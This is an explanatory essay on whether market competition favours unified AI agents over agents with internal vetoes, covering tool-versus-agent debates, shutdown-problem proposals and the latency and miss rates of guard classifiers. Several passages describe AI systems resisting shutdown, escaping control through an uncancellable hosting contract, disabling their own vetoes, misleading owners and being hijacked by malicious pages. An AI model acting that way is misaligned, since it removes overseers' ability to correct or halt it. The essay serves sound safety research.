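# Does competition favour unified AI agents over agents with internal vetoes?

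## The two designs and the argument that competition favours one of them

An AI agent is a computer system that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as sending messages, placing orders, editing files and running programs. Its builders have to decide how it chooses which proposed actions to take. At one extreme, a unified agent scores every option on a single scale and picks the highest. At the other, an agent with internal vetoes has several parts that can each block a proposal, and it acts only when none of them does. One argument in AI safety is that unified agents will displace agents with vetoes, even if vetoes make an agent safer, because they also make it slower and less profitable. If this argument is right, people who hope to make AI safe with internal vetoes may succeed in designing such systems but find that hardly anybody runs them.

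### One agent and three parts that can object

An agent that does the purchasing for a small furniture maker might have a planner, probably a language model, that proposes actions such as ordering timber, signing with a haulier or sending a supplier a file. Three other parts examine each proposal. The budget part checks the cost, the privacy part checks what customer data would leave the company, and the off-switch part checks whether staff could still halt the agent afterwards. A part "objects" by returning a no.

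Now a haulier offers to cut delivery costs by £9,000 a year in exchange for the full customer list.

A *unified maximizer* ranks all outcomes on one scale and takes the action with the highest expected value (the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probability). No part of the agent can block that action. The scale can include privacy. If it puts the loss of privacy at £4,000, the deal still has a net gain of £5,000, so the agent hands over the list. An agent with many concerns is therefore still unified if it adds them all up and a large enough gain on one can outweigh losses on the others.

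A *veto-structured agent* acts only if no part with a veto objects. The deal is worse than no deal by the privacy part's own measure, so that part vetoes it, and would still do so if the saving were £90,000. Let *v*₁, *v*₂ and *v*₃ be the values that the three parts assign, *a* the proposed action and *d* the default, meaning whatever happens if the agent does not go ahead. Given only these two options, the unified maximizer acts when the weighted sum of the *v*ᵢ(*a*) exceeds the weighted sum of the *v*ᵢ(*d*). The veto-structured agent acts only if *v*ᵢ(*a*) ≥ *v*ᵢ(*d*) for every *i*.

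This rule leaves some pairs of options unranked. Between a cheap haulier and a discreet one, the parts block a switch in either direction, even if the cheap one lowers its price by a few pounds. Theorists call such preferences *incomplete*. John Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* (2019) argues that, conversely, any preferences over finitely many options that contain no cycles match those of some committee whose members must all agree to a change. A system can therefore behave as though it had a committee inside without containing one. This distinction matters for competition because a committee that exists only as a mathematical description takes no time and uses no electricity.

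### The range between the extremes

Most real designs fall in between. They can be described generally as *k*-of-*n* approval, where at least *k* of *n* parts must approve an action. Under unanimity, *k* equals *n*. Lowering *k* reduces *false blocks*, which are good actions that a check stops, and increases *missed errors*, which are bad actions that it lets through. The haulier's offer, which only the privacy part opposes, would be blocked under unanimity but approved under any lower *k*.

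| Arrangement | When the agent acts | The haulier's offer |
|---|---|---|
| Unified maximizer | The action has the highest total value | Signs |
| Majority vote (2 of 3) | At least two parts approve | Signs |
| Unanimity (3 of 3) | No part objects | Declines |
| Veto over one kind of action | The privacy part approves, if data would leave the company | Declines, but orders timber without asking |
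| External approver | A manager consents | Waits for the manager |

Under majority rule, no single part holds a veto, although any two together can block a decision. An agent run this way only loosely resembles the veto-structured agent, so results about majority votes do not necessarily apply to unanimity.

Vetoes over particular kinds of action are already in commercial use. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, a classifier (a model that sorts its inputs into categories) examines each step before the agent takes it. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the classifier targets actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. The user previously approved each command, serving as an *external approver*, a person or system outside the agent whose consent the agent needs before acting. The classifier took over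 this job because, according to Vorwerck (2026) in *Running auto mode in production*, the person becomes the bottleneck once sessions last for hours or run in parallel.

A *tool AI* only supplies information or proposals and leaves every action to people, while an *agent AI* carries out the actions itself. An older argument, closely related to the one about vetoes, is that agent AIs tend to replace tool AIs for much the same reason.

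### Committees, ensembles and filters

All these arrangements contain an *internal check* or an outside substitute for one. An internal check is any component that can stop or send back a proposed action, whether or not it has goals of its own. A *subagent* is, more narrowly, a part of an agent that one can describe as having its own preferences or its own say in decisions. A commenter on the essay *Managed vs Unmanaged Agency* complained that people use the word for things as different as the members of a group that acts as one, a helper process to which a system delegates a task, and the personas in a reasoning scheme with several voices.

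Jan Kulveit's *Hierarchical Agency* (2024) offers a practical test, borrowed from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, for whether a collection of parts is an agent. The collection counts as one if we can predict it better by treating it as something with beliefs and goals. A corporation usually passes, and a random crowd does not. Kulveit, who wants a mathematical theory of agents made of agents, admits to having no fully satisfactory answer to when a collection is an agent. An agent with parts can still be unified. Kulveit suggests that some people run something like an "internal dictatorship", suppressing many of their own motivations. The definitions used here separate the two designs by whether a part can block an action.

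The three parts of the purchasing agent could be any of three quite different things.

The subagents could form a *committee* whose members have different goals. Better information will not make them agree, because they score the same outcome differently.

They could form an *ensemble*, in which the system combines the outputs of several models or runs into one decision. Suppose the furniture maker drops the specialised parts and asks three copies of one model, "Is this order good for the company?" All three now have the same goal, so if they disagree, at least one has made a mistake. Voting helps to the extent that the copies make mistakes on different cases. If they have *correlated errors*, meaning they tend to make mistakes on the same cases, the second and third opinions add little.

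A part could also be a *filter*, which tests proposals against a fixed criterion. Google built one into Chrome's AI agent, as described in *Google Adds Layered Defenses to Chrome* (The Hacker News, 2025). A planning model proposes an action, and a second model, the User Alignment Critic, judges whether it serves the user's stated goal. The critic sees only metadata about the action and none of the web page's untrusted content, so a malicious page cannot feed it instructions directly. If the critic vetoes the action, it sends feedback to the planner, which draws up a new plan. After repeated failures, the planner can hand control back to the user. Google concedes that the critic has less context than the planner but says its job is simpler, since it only approves or rejects. The critic's interests don't differ from the planner's official ones, since both are there to serve the user.

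People often use evidence about one of these as if it were evidence about another. Several runs voting on a mathematics problem can beat a single run, because the problem has a right answer and scattered errors tend to cancel. That is weak evidence about a committee, since no number of votes can establish how much privacy £9,000 is worth. Similarly, the fact that a filter needs little compute is not evidence that three subagents can negotiate with little compute. Theorems about bargaining between subagents assume that each has preferences over all the outcomes at stake. The Chrome critic lacks such preferences, so the theorems do not apply to it.

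### Why anyone wants internal vetoes

The main worry is that a very capable unified maximizer would try to stop people from switching it off. Almost any goal is easier to achieve if the agent keeps running, so the agent has a reason to resist. Because it ranks everything on one scale, it will act on that reason whenever resisting ranks above allowing the shutdown.

In the discussion beneath *Why Subagents?*, one reader suggested that if a coherent agent need not be a single maximizer, it might be enough to have one committee member veto every plan that would keep people from reaching the off switch. The reply was that the member with the veto must itself be a utility maximizer (an agent that picks whatever scores highest on some measure of value), so somebody still has to write a maximizer that leaves the off switch alone, which was the original problem.

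The purchasing agent shows how this could go wrong. Suppose the planner proposes moving the agent's software to an outside host, under a contract that the staff cannot cancel and that obliges the host to restart the agent whenever it stops. A part that only checks whether the off switch still works will approve the contract, because the switch itself is unchanged, but the staff will no longer be able to use it to keep the agent off.

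The reply is right that a veto moves the difficulty elsewhere, but the veto may also reduce it. A part that can only block plans has to recognise one class of bad plan, and it cannot carry out bad plans of its own. However, it has to predict a plan's consequences about as well as the planner does, or it will fail to block a bad plan that is clever enough.

*A Shutdown Problem Proposal* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2024) works the idea out for a toy case. The agent acts, a shutdown button is then either pressed or not, and the agent acts again. The agent contains two subagents. One scores outcomes by *u*₁, which rewards the ordinary task, and the other by *u*₂, which rewards shutting down. Both must agree on each action, and otherwise the agent takes a default action. The first subagent calculates as though the button will certainly stay unpressed, and the second as though it will certainly be pressed.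 Each will therefore give the other full control in the case it treats as impossible, and once the button is either pressed or not, the subagent that assumed correctly takes over. Both also assume that their actions cannot influence the button, so neither should gain, by its own calculation, from tampering with it. Wentworth and Lorell are least confident in this last claim.

They acknowledge gaps in the design. Somebody still has to write *u*₂, and it "definitely needs to work". If the default is "do nothing", the shutdown subagent will veto everything unless some action does better by *u*₂ than doing nothing. The veto also doesn't determine which of the many acceptable actions the two subagents will settle on. *Nash Bargaining between Subagents doesn't solve the Shutdown Problem*, a reply, addresses this last gap by considering a standard rule for dividing the gains from agreement, and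 concludes that the rule doesn't solve the problem.

### The argument in five premises

Suppose that researchers solve all of this and veto-structured agents turn out to be safer. The argument from competition says that few people will use them anyway. It needs five premises:

1. Vetoes cost time and computation.
2. Vetoes pass up gains.
3. The errors that vetoes prevent do not repay those costs.
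4. Builders and buyers choose between designs by the resulting performance.
5. This selection is strong enough to displace the costlier design.

Let *c* be the average value per action of the time and computation that the checks use, *g* the average value lost to false blocks and compromises, and *b* the average loss avoided because a check stopped a bad action. The first two premises imply that *c* and *g* are greater than zero. The third is that *b* is smaller than *c* + *g*, and it can be false even if the first two are true.

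The result depends heavily on whose losses are included in *b*. Suppose that *c* is £1, *g* is £3 and *b* is £10. Counting everybody, the checks are worth £6 per action. But if customers bear most of the harm from a leaked customer list and the furniture maker bears only a tenth, then *b* is £1 for the company and the checks lose it £3 per action, so it will buy the agent without them. Competition can therefore favour agents without vetoes even where vetoes are good for the world. A law that made the company pay for the leak could reverse the result without any change to the technology.

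Premise 2 has a stronger form, which concerns logic more than accounting. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), Wentworth and Lorell argue that incomplete preferences lead to a *dominated strategy*, meaning that another available strategy is at least as good by every standard the agent has and better by at least one. Wentworth had denied this in 2019. The earlier essay is still useful on selection, because it treats evolution and market competition as reasons to expect *efficient* systems and then points to financial markets, which it describes as efficient without being single maximizers. On that view, competition favours efficient systems whether or not they are unified, so it would select against vetoes only if vetoes are wasteful.

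*Managed vs Unmanaged Agency* comes closer to the first three premises taken together. It reports that closely managed subagents "seem meaningfully weaker in surprisingly many ways", but this is an impression, not a measured result. A commenter replied that taking options away can also make an agent more capable. For example, someone who is forced by others to eat healthily may have more energy for everything else.

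The last two premises are about people and markets. In *competitive selection*, buyers and builders copy the designs that do better by their standards and drop the others. If a furniture maker picks an agent because its accountant trusts the brand, premise 4 fails for that sale. Premise 5 can fail even when premise 4 holds. If vetoes make an agent two per cent worse, but rival products differ by twenty per cent for unrelated reasons, the vetoes will hardly affect which product wins.

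### Losing to rivals and losing the vetoes from within

An agent could also lose its vetoes in a world with no other agents and no customers. The subagents in *Why Not Subagents?* do better by signing a contract under which each gives up some of its vetoes, until together they act as a single maximizer. A commenter on *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* argued that each subagent has an incentive to destroy the other before the button press, "to get rid of that annoying veto".

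This section concerns customers' choices, such as that of the furniture maker who compares two products and buys the one without the privacy part. The danger that customers will reject agents with vetoes needs a different remedy from the danger that an agent will dismantle its own. To prevent the second, a builder needs vetoes that the rest of the system cannot bargain away or disable, and making the checks cheaper would not help. Cheaper checks might win back a customer who has bought a product without them, but making the vetoes tamper-proof would not.

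Training is somewhat harder to classify. *Why Not Subagents?* allows that a designer might choose an agent's preferences beforehand, or that evolution or stochastic gradient descent (the small repeated adjustments by which neural networks learn) might shape them. If a company trains its agent on a performance score, training might gradually remove the vetoes because they lower the score. The subagents would have negotiated nothing, and the pressure would come from a score the builders picked, so this would count as selection from outside.

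## Why advisory AI tends to be replaced by AI that acts

The argument that agents with vetoes lose out resembles an older one about AI that only gives advice. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, declined to recommend the Singularity Institute, a charity that worked on the dangers of advanced AI. He objected, among other things, that the institute assumed, with almost no argument, that an advanced AI would be an agent. Most software is not an agent. Google Maps, for example, scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the user decides whether to drive it.

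### Karnofsky's tool AI

Karnofsky described a tool and an agent as programs that both start by calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given the existing data. The agent then takes that action, while the tool summarises the calculation for the user, along with other actions that would score well. As long as programmers can separate the calculation from what follows it, they can leave out the instruction to act. Karnofsky thought that a highly capable AI run this way could be "extraordinarily useful but far more safe". A tool and its user together behave like an agent with an external approver who can veto every action.

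Some critics replied that a tool has to gather data to score its options well, and that gathering data is already a kind of action. Karnofsky answered that the tool could treat its data as fixed and recommend gathering more. Over time, he added, people could let it skip human review of particular steps once experience had shown that they worked. This is a bigger concession than it seems, because an approver might disappear in this way, one step at a time and each time for a sensible reason.

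Others replied that people would build agents anyway, to get ahead of their rivals. Karnofsky answered that anyone so reckless would also ignore theories of safe AI, so the right precaution was security against dangerous launches. He may be right, but this doesn't refute the prediction that people would build agents. A commenter on *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a thread about this part of the critique, observed that the technology for a very capable tool is also enough to build an agent, and that demand for agents would be no lower than before.

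### The approving human as the weak step

Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, a reply to Karnofsky, argues that tool AI would not last even if everyone started with it. The claim is mostly about what users will choose, and "want" in the title is figurative. Part of the case is economic, since users want results and advice is only a substitute. For example, people who ask Google Maps for a route would rather be driven there.

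The person who acts on an AI's advice also slows decisions down. If that person accounts for half the time a decision takes, even an infinitely fast machine can only double the speed, a limit that engineers call Amdahl's law. As the machine gets faster, the person accounts for a larger share of the delay. At some point a firm may gain by switching to an AI that is worse in other respects but needs nobody's approval. Gwern's example is high-frequency trading, where a firm that involved many people in its decisions could not compete. The speed of this trading also makes it hard for staff to step in when the software goes wrong.

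Gwern's evidence that the human also adds errors comes mainly from "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of chess programs. At first grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By the early 2000s the players, many of them no longer grandmasters, left most of the play to the programs but still helped considerably by choosing between moves that several programs suggested. From around 2007, players increasingly won because their human opponents made mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. People now contribute mostly by preparing openings.

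This is good evidence about chess, where everyone agrees on what counts as winning. It applies less well to the furniture maker, whose manager may know things about what the company wants that no purchasing agent has learnt. Human error now causes most airline accidents, and Gwern doubts whether a pilot who oversees an autopilot makes flying safer on balance. This example is weaker because accident counts don't include the accidents that pilots prevented.

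People who approve an AI's actions may also stop checking them. Drivers who always follow the satnav lose the ability to notice when it is wrong. Gwern reports that the US Air Force struggled to hire and keep enough pilots to oversee its drones, and saw signs that the workload was leading the remaining pilots to approve actions without scrutiny, though they still formally had a veto.

### Choosing what to learn from

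Gwern also argues that agents will be better even at giving answers, because a system learns more when it can choose what to look at.

Suppose the furniture maker wants to find the temperature above which a glue fails, to within a fraction ε of the possible range. A system that receives test results at random temperatures needs on the order of 1/ε results, or about a thousand for a precision of one part in a thousand. A system that picks each temperature can test the middle of the remaining range and halve it every time, so it needs on the order of log(1/ε) tests, or about ten. Gwern cites this kind of saving from the theory of active learning, in which a program requests the examples it expects to learn most from.

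An AI sometimes has to act to produce the examples it needs to learn from. A robot arm moving at random will almost never pick up a cup, so a record of its movements contains hardly any successes to learn from. The Go program AlphaGo reached professional level by predicting moves from human games and became superhuman only after playing against itself. A program that has studied only human games can also play very badly against a crude strategy, such as copying its moves, because nobody in those games played that way.

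However, Gwern uses "action" very broadly, to include choosing which parts of an input a neural network focuses on, how long it computes, which examples it trains on and what experiments it runs in the world. A tool in Karnofsky's sense can do nearly all of this inside the computer, and would need permission only for the experiments outside it. Gwern also admits that systems that make all these choices are harder to build and can need far more computation to train.

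GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, learnt by predicting a fixed body of text, without acting on anything, yet Gwern was struck by how well it could imitate agents. This suggests that a system can become quite capable without acting, and that builders cannot keep agency out of a system just by not training for it.

### The superset proof, and a tool that recommends its own promotion

Gwern also offers a very short proof that agents are at least as good as tools. An agent that takes no actions except communicating is a tool. Let 𝒯 be the set of ways a tool can behave and 𝒜 the set of ways an agent can behave. Then 𝒯 is contained in 𝒜, and the best member of a larger set is at least as good as the best member of a smaller one:

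max over 𝒜 of *V* ≥ max over 𝒯 of *V*,

where *V* is the value of the results. Where acting helps, the agent does better. Where it doesn't help, the agent refrains and draws level. Gwern adds a condition: the agent needs enough data to learn when to stop acting, and it must look far enough ahead for its exploration to pay off. The condition is necessary because the proof compares the best behaviours *available* to each design. An actual agent may behave much worse than the best it could do.

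Stuart Armstrong's *Tools want to become agents* reaches a similar conclusion without mentioning markets. Suppose somebody asks a tool AI for the best plan to achieve a goal with the resources at hand. One of those resources is the AI itself, which may be far better at the job than anything else its owner has. For almost any goal, the best plan is therefore "turn me into an agent AI with that goal", and this plan gets better as the AI gets smarter. The proposal could also be less direct, such as a complicated plan that happens to copy the AI's software into an agent, or one that leaves people constantly consulting the tool and always doing what it recommends.

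In the discussion that followed, one reader objected that a tool with a finite task would do the task and stop. The reply was that "suggest a plan and stop" puts no limit on what the plan contains. Another reply conceded that the argument clearly works only in a toy setting, and that working out how far it generalises would be a much longer project.

Armstrong adds that a tool might mislead its owner about this part of the plan. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) suggests a way for designers to avoid this. An adviser whose score depends on results has an incentive to make its advice persuasive, since rejected advice produces nothing. Designers can instead score each plan by its expected result *given that the client accepts it*. The chance of acceptance then doesn't affect the score, so the adviser gains nothing by manipulating the client. This doesn't answer the rest of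 Armstrong's argument, because "make me an agent" could still be the plan with the best expected result once accepted. Drexler also concedes that if developers compete for users, the most popular advisers may be the most seductive.

### Testing the proof on vetoes

An agent without vetoes could behave exactly like one with vetoes by declining the proposals that the checks would have stopped, and it would not need to run the checks. So the superset proof seems to apply here too. It still depends on Gwern's condition, which matters much more here because the agent now has to recognise for itself when to stop.

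Suppose the purchasing agent makes 100 proposals. Ninety would each gain the company £100, and ten would each lose it £2,000. If the agent carries out all of them, the company loses £11,000. If a check stops eight of the bad proposals and, by mistake, nine of the good ones, the company gains £8,100 from the remaining good proposals and loses £4,000 on the two bad ones, leaving it £4,100 ahead. To match that without a veto, the agent would have to spot at least eight of the ten bad proposals itself, even if it never declined a good one. If it could spot all ten, the company would make £9,000 and the check would be a waste of money.

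Whether the agent can do this depends on why it makes bad proposals. If it only lacks information, no veto is needed, because the builder can pass the check's findings to the planner as advice, and a unified agent can weigh them along with everything else. But if a malicious web page has taken control of the planner, advice is useless. Chrome's critic can still help then because it never reads the page and its rejections are binding.

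The agent might also understand the harm and give it little weight. Better predictions would not then stop the unified purchasing agent from trading the customer list for cheaper haulage. It would do better than the veto-structured agent by its own measure, but the customers would judge that it did worse. The superset proof holds only if the agent scores outcomes by the same standard as whoever is judging it, and people who want vetoes doubt that it does.

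The proof also works in the other direction, because an agent whose checks never block anything behaves just like an agent without checks. If builders can set how strict the checks are, an agent with vetoes can therefore do everything a unified agent does, apart from the resources used to run the checks. A tool can't match an agent this way, because no setting allows it to act. Comparing sets of possible behaviours is therefore a reasonable way to argue for agents over tools, but it settles very little about whether unified agents have an advantage over agents with vetoes.

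### Which points need a slow human

Gwern's most intuitive point, that users want results, is a weak argument against internal vetoes. A purchasing agent with internal vetoes can still order the timber a customer wants, and it disappoints the customer only when a check blocks a worthwhile purchase.

The points about delay, staffing and inattention depend almost entirely on the approver being a person. A classifier does not become less attentive after five hundred approvals, and a company that needs more checking can run more copies of it. Each check still takes some time and computation, but the agent does not have to wait for a person to read the request.

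The lesson from chess applies partly to internal checks. In advanced chess people selected the moves, so they could replace a good move with a bad one. A check that can only block is less dangerous, though it can push the planner to its second choice. If the check judges the same question as the planner but much less well, most of its objections will be mistakes, however fast it is. Human players fell behind because the programs kept improving and the players didn't. An internal check need not fall behind, because a builder can upgrade it whenever it upgrades the planner. A gap in skill also doesn't cause the same problem in a committee whose members have different goals, since a member that protects privacy can be right to object to the sale of customer data even if it is bad at buying timber.

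Gwern's argument about learning applies to a fast check as much as to a slow person, provided that the check covers exploratory actions. If a check stops the agent from ever trying an unfamiliar supplier, the agent cannot find out which unfamiliar suppliers are good, even if each refusal takes a millisecond. A veto on sending out customer data would limit learning much less, because it would block very few useful experiments.

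Armstrong's argument also applies to the veto-structured agent. For many goals, a plan that includes switching off the privacy part will score higher with the planner than one that leaves it on. But the agent has some protection that the tool's owner lacks, because the privacy part can veto the plan first.

### Doubts about the strength of the pressure

Drexler argues that economic competition does not require open-ended, self-directed agents. Customers pay for services, such as driving a car or designing a spacecraft, and care about their scope, quality and reliability. He expects developers to meet this demand with many specialised systems. LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines these systems as delivering bounded results using bounded resources in bounded time. Some of these services would be agents, so he objects less to AI that acts than to a single AI that does everything.

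Drexler also disputes that people must slow things down. He argues that they can participate in a process, guide it by setting its objectives, or monitor it so that they can intervene, and that only participation causes delay. Drexler agrees with Gwern that speed will favour direct control by AI in missile guidance and financial trading. But strategic decisions are less urgent and have higher stakes. An AI that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, and a person can choose between them without losing much. In design work, a person's involvement helps make the product good, because somebody has to say what they want.

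Drexler argues that engineers naturally build complex systems out of separate components, and that independent components can review and attack one another's proposals. This is the part of his case most relevant to internal vetoes, since on this view checks are ordinary engineering practice. His claim that different tasks call for different systems has held up less well, because one language model now handles many of the tasks he would have given to specialists. But developers still put separate components around such models, such as the Chrome critic. Drexler thought that even with services available, somebody would probably build unified agents unless others actively prevented it.

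Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, distinguishes systems that search for every possible way to achieve a goal from "weak pseudo-agents", which push reliably towards a goal without such a search. One example of the latter is a house-tidying machine that runs on a huge number of if-then rules. Gwern's essay mostly omits this distinction. Customers want to hand over an objective and have the system achieve it, which favours some goal-directedness. But a customer who cannot state an objective precisely has reason to avoid a system that pursues it to the letter. Grace therefore expects buyers to prefer an intermediate level of goal-directedness, at which the system does most of what they want without side effects bad enough to outweigh the benefits. Similarly, employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who advance the company's interests in unforeseen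 ways.

If Grace is right, AI that acts could replace AI that advises without unified maximizers gaining any advantage. But Grace still expects the market to settle on more agency than would be best for society, because some of the harm falls on people other than the buyer. Grace also stresses that each of these pressures has a finite strength, which nobody can determine by argument alone.

Gwern concedes that regulation, fear of rare disasters, and worries about many systems failing together (if somebody hacked a whole fleet of drones, for instance) "may slow or stop the adoption of Agent AIs". But Gwern argues that the pressure to adopt agents will always be there, and predicts that people will prefer them unless they are considerably worse than tools. Internal vetoes could help agents spread under those conditions, because a check that makes disasters less likely removes one of the reasons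 to stay with tools.

### The forecast now that agents are in wide use

For some years after ChatGPT's release in 2022, the most popular AI systems mostly answered questions, much as Karnofsky had imagined. Then the large developers turned to agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page from If Anyone Builds It, collects their announcements from 2025. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, expected agents to "join the workforce" that year, Microsoft built its developer conference around them, and xAI and Google used similar language. The page's explanation, that users want agents and investors are excited about them, is close to Gwern's. Announcements are weak evidence of use, but agents that write and run code, browse the web and work for hours at a time are now ordinary products.

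Gwern was largely right about tools and agents. One of the futures Grace sketched, in which demand is mostly for systems that turn an input into an output without trying to bring anything about, now looks unlikely. But the spread of agents doesn't show that the successful ones are unified, so her distinction between systems that act and systems that maximise still holds. Claude Code's move away from user approval fits Gwern's forecast, but the classifier that replaced the user can still block an action.

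## The time and computation a veto costs

The classifier in Claude Code takes time to run and uses hardware that costs money. The same is true of any check, so the first premise of the argument from competition, that vetoes take time and computation, is hard to deny. But the amount varies from almost nothing to several times the agent's own working time.

### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law gives the gain to a whole job when one part of it speeds up. If that part takes a share *p* of the original time and becomes *s* times faster, the whole job becomes

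1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

times faster. Even if the part ends up taking no time at all, the gain is only 1/(1 − *p*).

In the trading example from *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the human overseer takes half the total time (*p* = ½), so removing the overseer can at most double the speed.

When a check takes a fixed amount of time, a firm gains more speed by removing it as its AI gets faster. Suppose an overseer and a program each take 10 seconds per decision. Removing the overseer cuts the total from 20 seconds to 10, so the firm decides twice as fast. If a better program needs only 1 second, removing the overseer cuts the total from 11 seconds to 1, so the firm decides eleven times as fast. An automated check can avoid this problem if it speeds up along with the agent.

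### A formula for the slowdown

Let *a* be the average time an agent needs to decide on an action and carry it out. A check examines a share *q* of the actions and delays each of those by *d*. It wrongly blocks a fraction *f* of the good actions it examines, and after each false block the agent loses a time *r* finding another way. The average extra time per action is *q*(*d* + *fr*), so the work takes longer by a factor of

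*S* = 1 + *q*(*d* + *fr*)/*a*.

The formula leaves out the time an agent loses after the check rightly stops a bad action. That time is better subtracted from the benefit of stopping the action. The formula also assumes that the agent does nothing useful while it waits.

If *a* is 10 seconds and a manager at the furniture maker spends 20 seconds approving each action and never blocks a good one, *S* is 1 + 20/10, or 3. If a classifier instead takes 0.5 seconds on 30% of the actions, with *f* at 0.4% and *r* at 10 seconds, *S* is 1 + 0.3 × (0.5 + 0.04)/10, or about 1.016. A job that takes ten hours unchecked would take thirty hours with the manager and about ten hours and ten minutes with the classifier. If an hour's delay costs the company £30, the manager adds about 17p per action, excluding wages, and the classifier adds roughly a tenth of a penny, excluding computing costs.

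These times are assumptions, and changing them shows which ones matter.

| Case | *S* |
|---|---|
| Manager approves every action | 3.00 |
| Manager approves one action in twenty | 1.10 |
| Classifier checks 30% of actions | 1.016 |
| Same classifier, but the agent needs only 1 second per action | 1.16 |
| Same classifier, but each false block waits ten minutes for a person | 1.09 |

Even occasional human approval adds about six times as much overhead as the classifier. This is a problem for designs that let a model decide when to involve a person. In *SAFETY SENTRY*, Chen, Hu and Wang (2026) trained a small guard model that allows an action, refuses it or asks the user, with an adjustable threshold for asking. Asking was the right answer for 34% of the steps in their test set. At that rate, the 20-second manager would slow the agent by a factor of 1.68. The test set draws partly on safety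 benchmarks, so ordinary work probably contains fewer doubtful cases.

The formula understates the delay when one person approves actions for many agents. One engineer whom Vorwerck interviewed keeps three or four sessions running at once, so a pause in one of them matters less. But a person who needs 20 seconds per approval can approve only three actions a minute, however many agents are waiting. Ten unchecked agents would take sixty actions a minute, so a single approver would slow the group by a factor of twenty.

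### Measured delays

The assumed times are realistic for a check that makes one call to a small model, though ten seconds per action is a little high. The guard in *StepGuard* (2026) took 0.6 seconds per call when it inspected every action on AgentDojo, a set of test tasks for agents that use software tools. This was 7.24% of total task time, which implies a slowdown factor of about 1.08 and leaves about 7.7 seconds for the rest of the work on each action. *VIGIL* (2026) puts a coding agent's average shell command at four to six seconds, not counting the time the model takes to choose it.

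A system can avoid most of the delay by using a slow model to check only a few actions. In *Agent-Sentry* (2026), deterministic checks settle most actions within milliseconds, and a model that takes 1.2 seconds judges only the remaining 3.1%. The average delay is 0.073 seconds per run, compared with 2.4 seconds if the model judged every action.

Checks that involve deliberation take much longer than simpler ones. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) timed several guards for simulated robots over a whole episode. Purely rule-based checking took practically no time, and guards that made a single model call per check took 0.12 to 0.60 seconds. A debate among several models took 9.72 seconds, and a guard that reasoned about every low-level movement took 22.81 seconds. The debate is the closest of these to a committee, so the short times for filters are a poor guide to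 how long a committee would take.

Some guards for software agents are slow too. *ToolFence* (2026) presents a guard that approves expected actions by fixed rules and sends only the others to a model. Even so, tasks took 10.3 seconds with this guard, compared with 6.31 seconds without one. CaMeL, a rival defence, repeatedly calls a model to write code and runs that code under restrictions. With CaMeL, tasks took 81.7 seconds, almost thirteen times as long as with no guard.

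Recovery can also take up much of the time. In *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026), a guard returns risky plans to the agent with comments, and the average time per step rose from 1.88 to 6.98 seconds. This 3.7-fold slowdown is worse than the manager's in the assumed case, and it includes the time the agent spends replanning, which the formula counts under *r*. However, the 1.88 seconds covers only planning. If carrying out each action took another five seconds, the same delay would slow the agent by a factor of about 1.7.

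### Running several checks

The purchasing agent has three parts that can object. Suppose that the budget part needs 0.1 seconds, the privacy part 0.5 and the off-switch part 1.5. The total delay is 2.1 seconds if they run one after another, but only 1.5 seconds, the time the slowest part needs, if they run at the same time. In general, if check *i* takes time *d*ᵢ, checks in sequence take *d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *d*ₙ, and parallel checks take the largest *d*ᵢ. Adding a fourth check in parallel would therefore add no delay if it took 1.5 seconds or less.

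OpenAI (2025) recommends this arrangement for independent questions about the same material, with a final agent to combine the answers. The final agent adds time, but a unanimity rule doesn't need one, because a program can immediately check whether any part returned a no.

Running the three parts in parallel saves time but not computation, since all of them still run. If they run in sequence, the system can skip the remaining checks after a veto, though this saves little when most proposals pass. Running them in parallel also does not reduce false blocks. If each part wrongly blocks a different 0.4% of good actions, together they block about 1.2%, whether they run in parallel or in sequence.

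A check can also run while the agent works. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a guide for developers, recommends this when speed matters more than avoiding wasted work. It recommends making the agent wait when starting it would be too costly or risky. The purchasing agent could draft a contract while the privacy part reads the haulier's terms, and discard the draft after a veto. But it would have to wait for the check before sending the customer list, because a later veto couldn't get the list back.

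Committees gain less from parallel computation. If their subagents bargain, each offer depends on the reply to the last one, so the rounds have to run in sequence.

### How Claude Code's gate stays cheap

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering account from March 2026, describes a gate that checks only the actions most likely to do harm. The agent reads files and searches code without a check because neither can change anything. It also edits files inside the user's project without a check, because the user can review those edits through version control (software that records every change).

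Shell commands, web requests and calls to outside services go to the classifier, which has two stages. The first outputs only yes or no and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage examines the same material and reasons step by step before deciding. Because the two stages receive almost identical input, the second can reuse most of the processing from the first. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the classifier can also reuse its verdict on a network destination until new content enters the conversation.

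The average delay per action is *d*₁ + *ud*₂, where *d*₁ and *d*₂ are the times the first and second stages take and *u* is the share of actions the first stage flags. With an assumed 0.3 seconds for the first stage, 2.4 seconds for the second and *u* at 8.5%, the average is about 0.5 seconds. Reasoning about every action would raise the average to 2.4 seconds. Anthropic's announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, mentions only a possible "small impact" on cost and delay.

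Anthropic tested the stages on 10,000 real actions from its own staff's sessions. The first stage alone blocked 8.5% of the harmless actions, and the two together blocked 0.4%. But adding the second stage also raised the share of violations missed, from 6.6% to 17% in 52 real cases where the agent had gone beyond what the user authorised, and from 1.8% to 5.7% in 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

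The gate blocks an action only if both stages flag it. The second stage can therefore allow good actions that the first stage flagged, but it can also allow bad ones, and it can't catch any that the first stage missed. With this design, fewer wrongly blocked actions unavoidably come with more missed bad ones. How much the miss rate rises is uncertain, because a sample of 52 is compatible with a true rate from about 9% to 30%.

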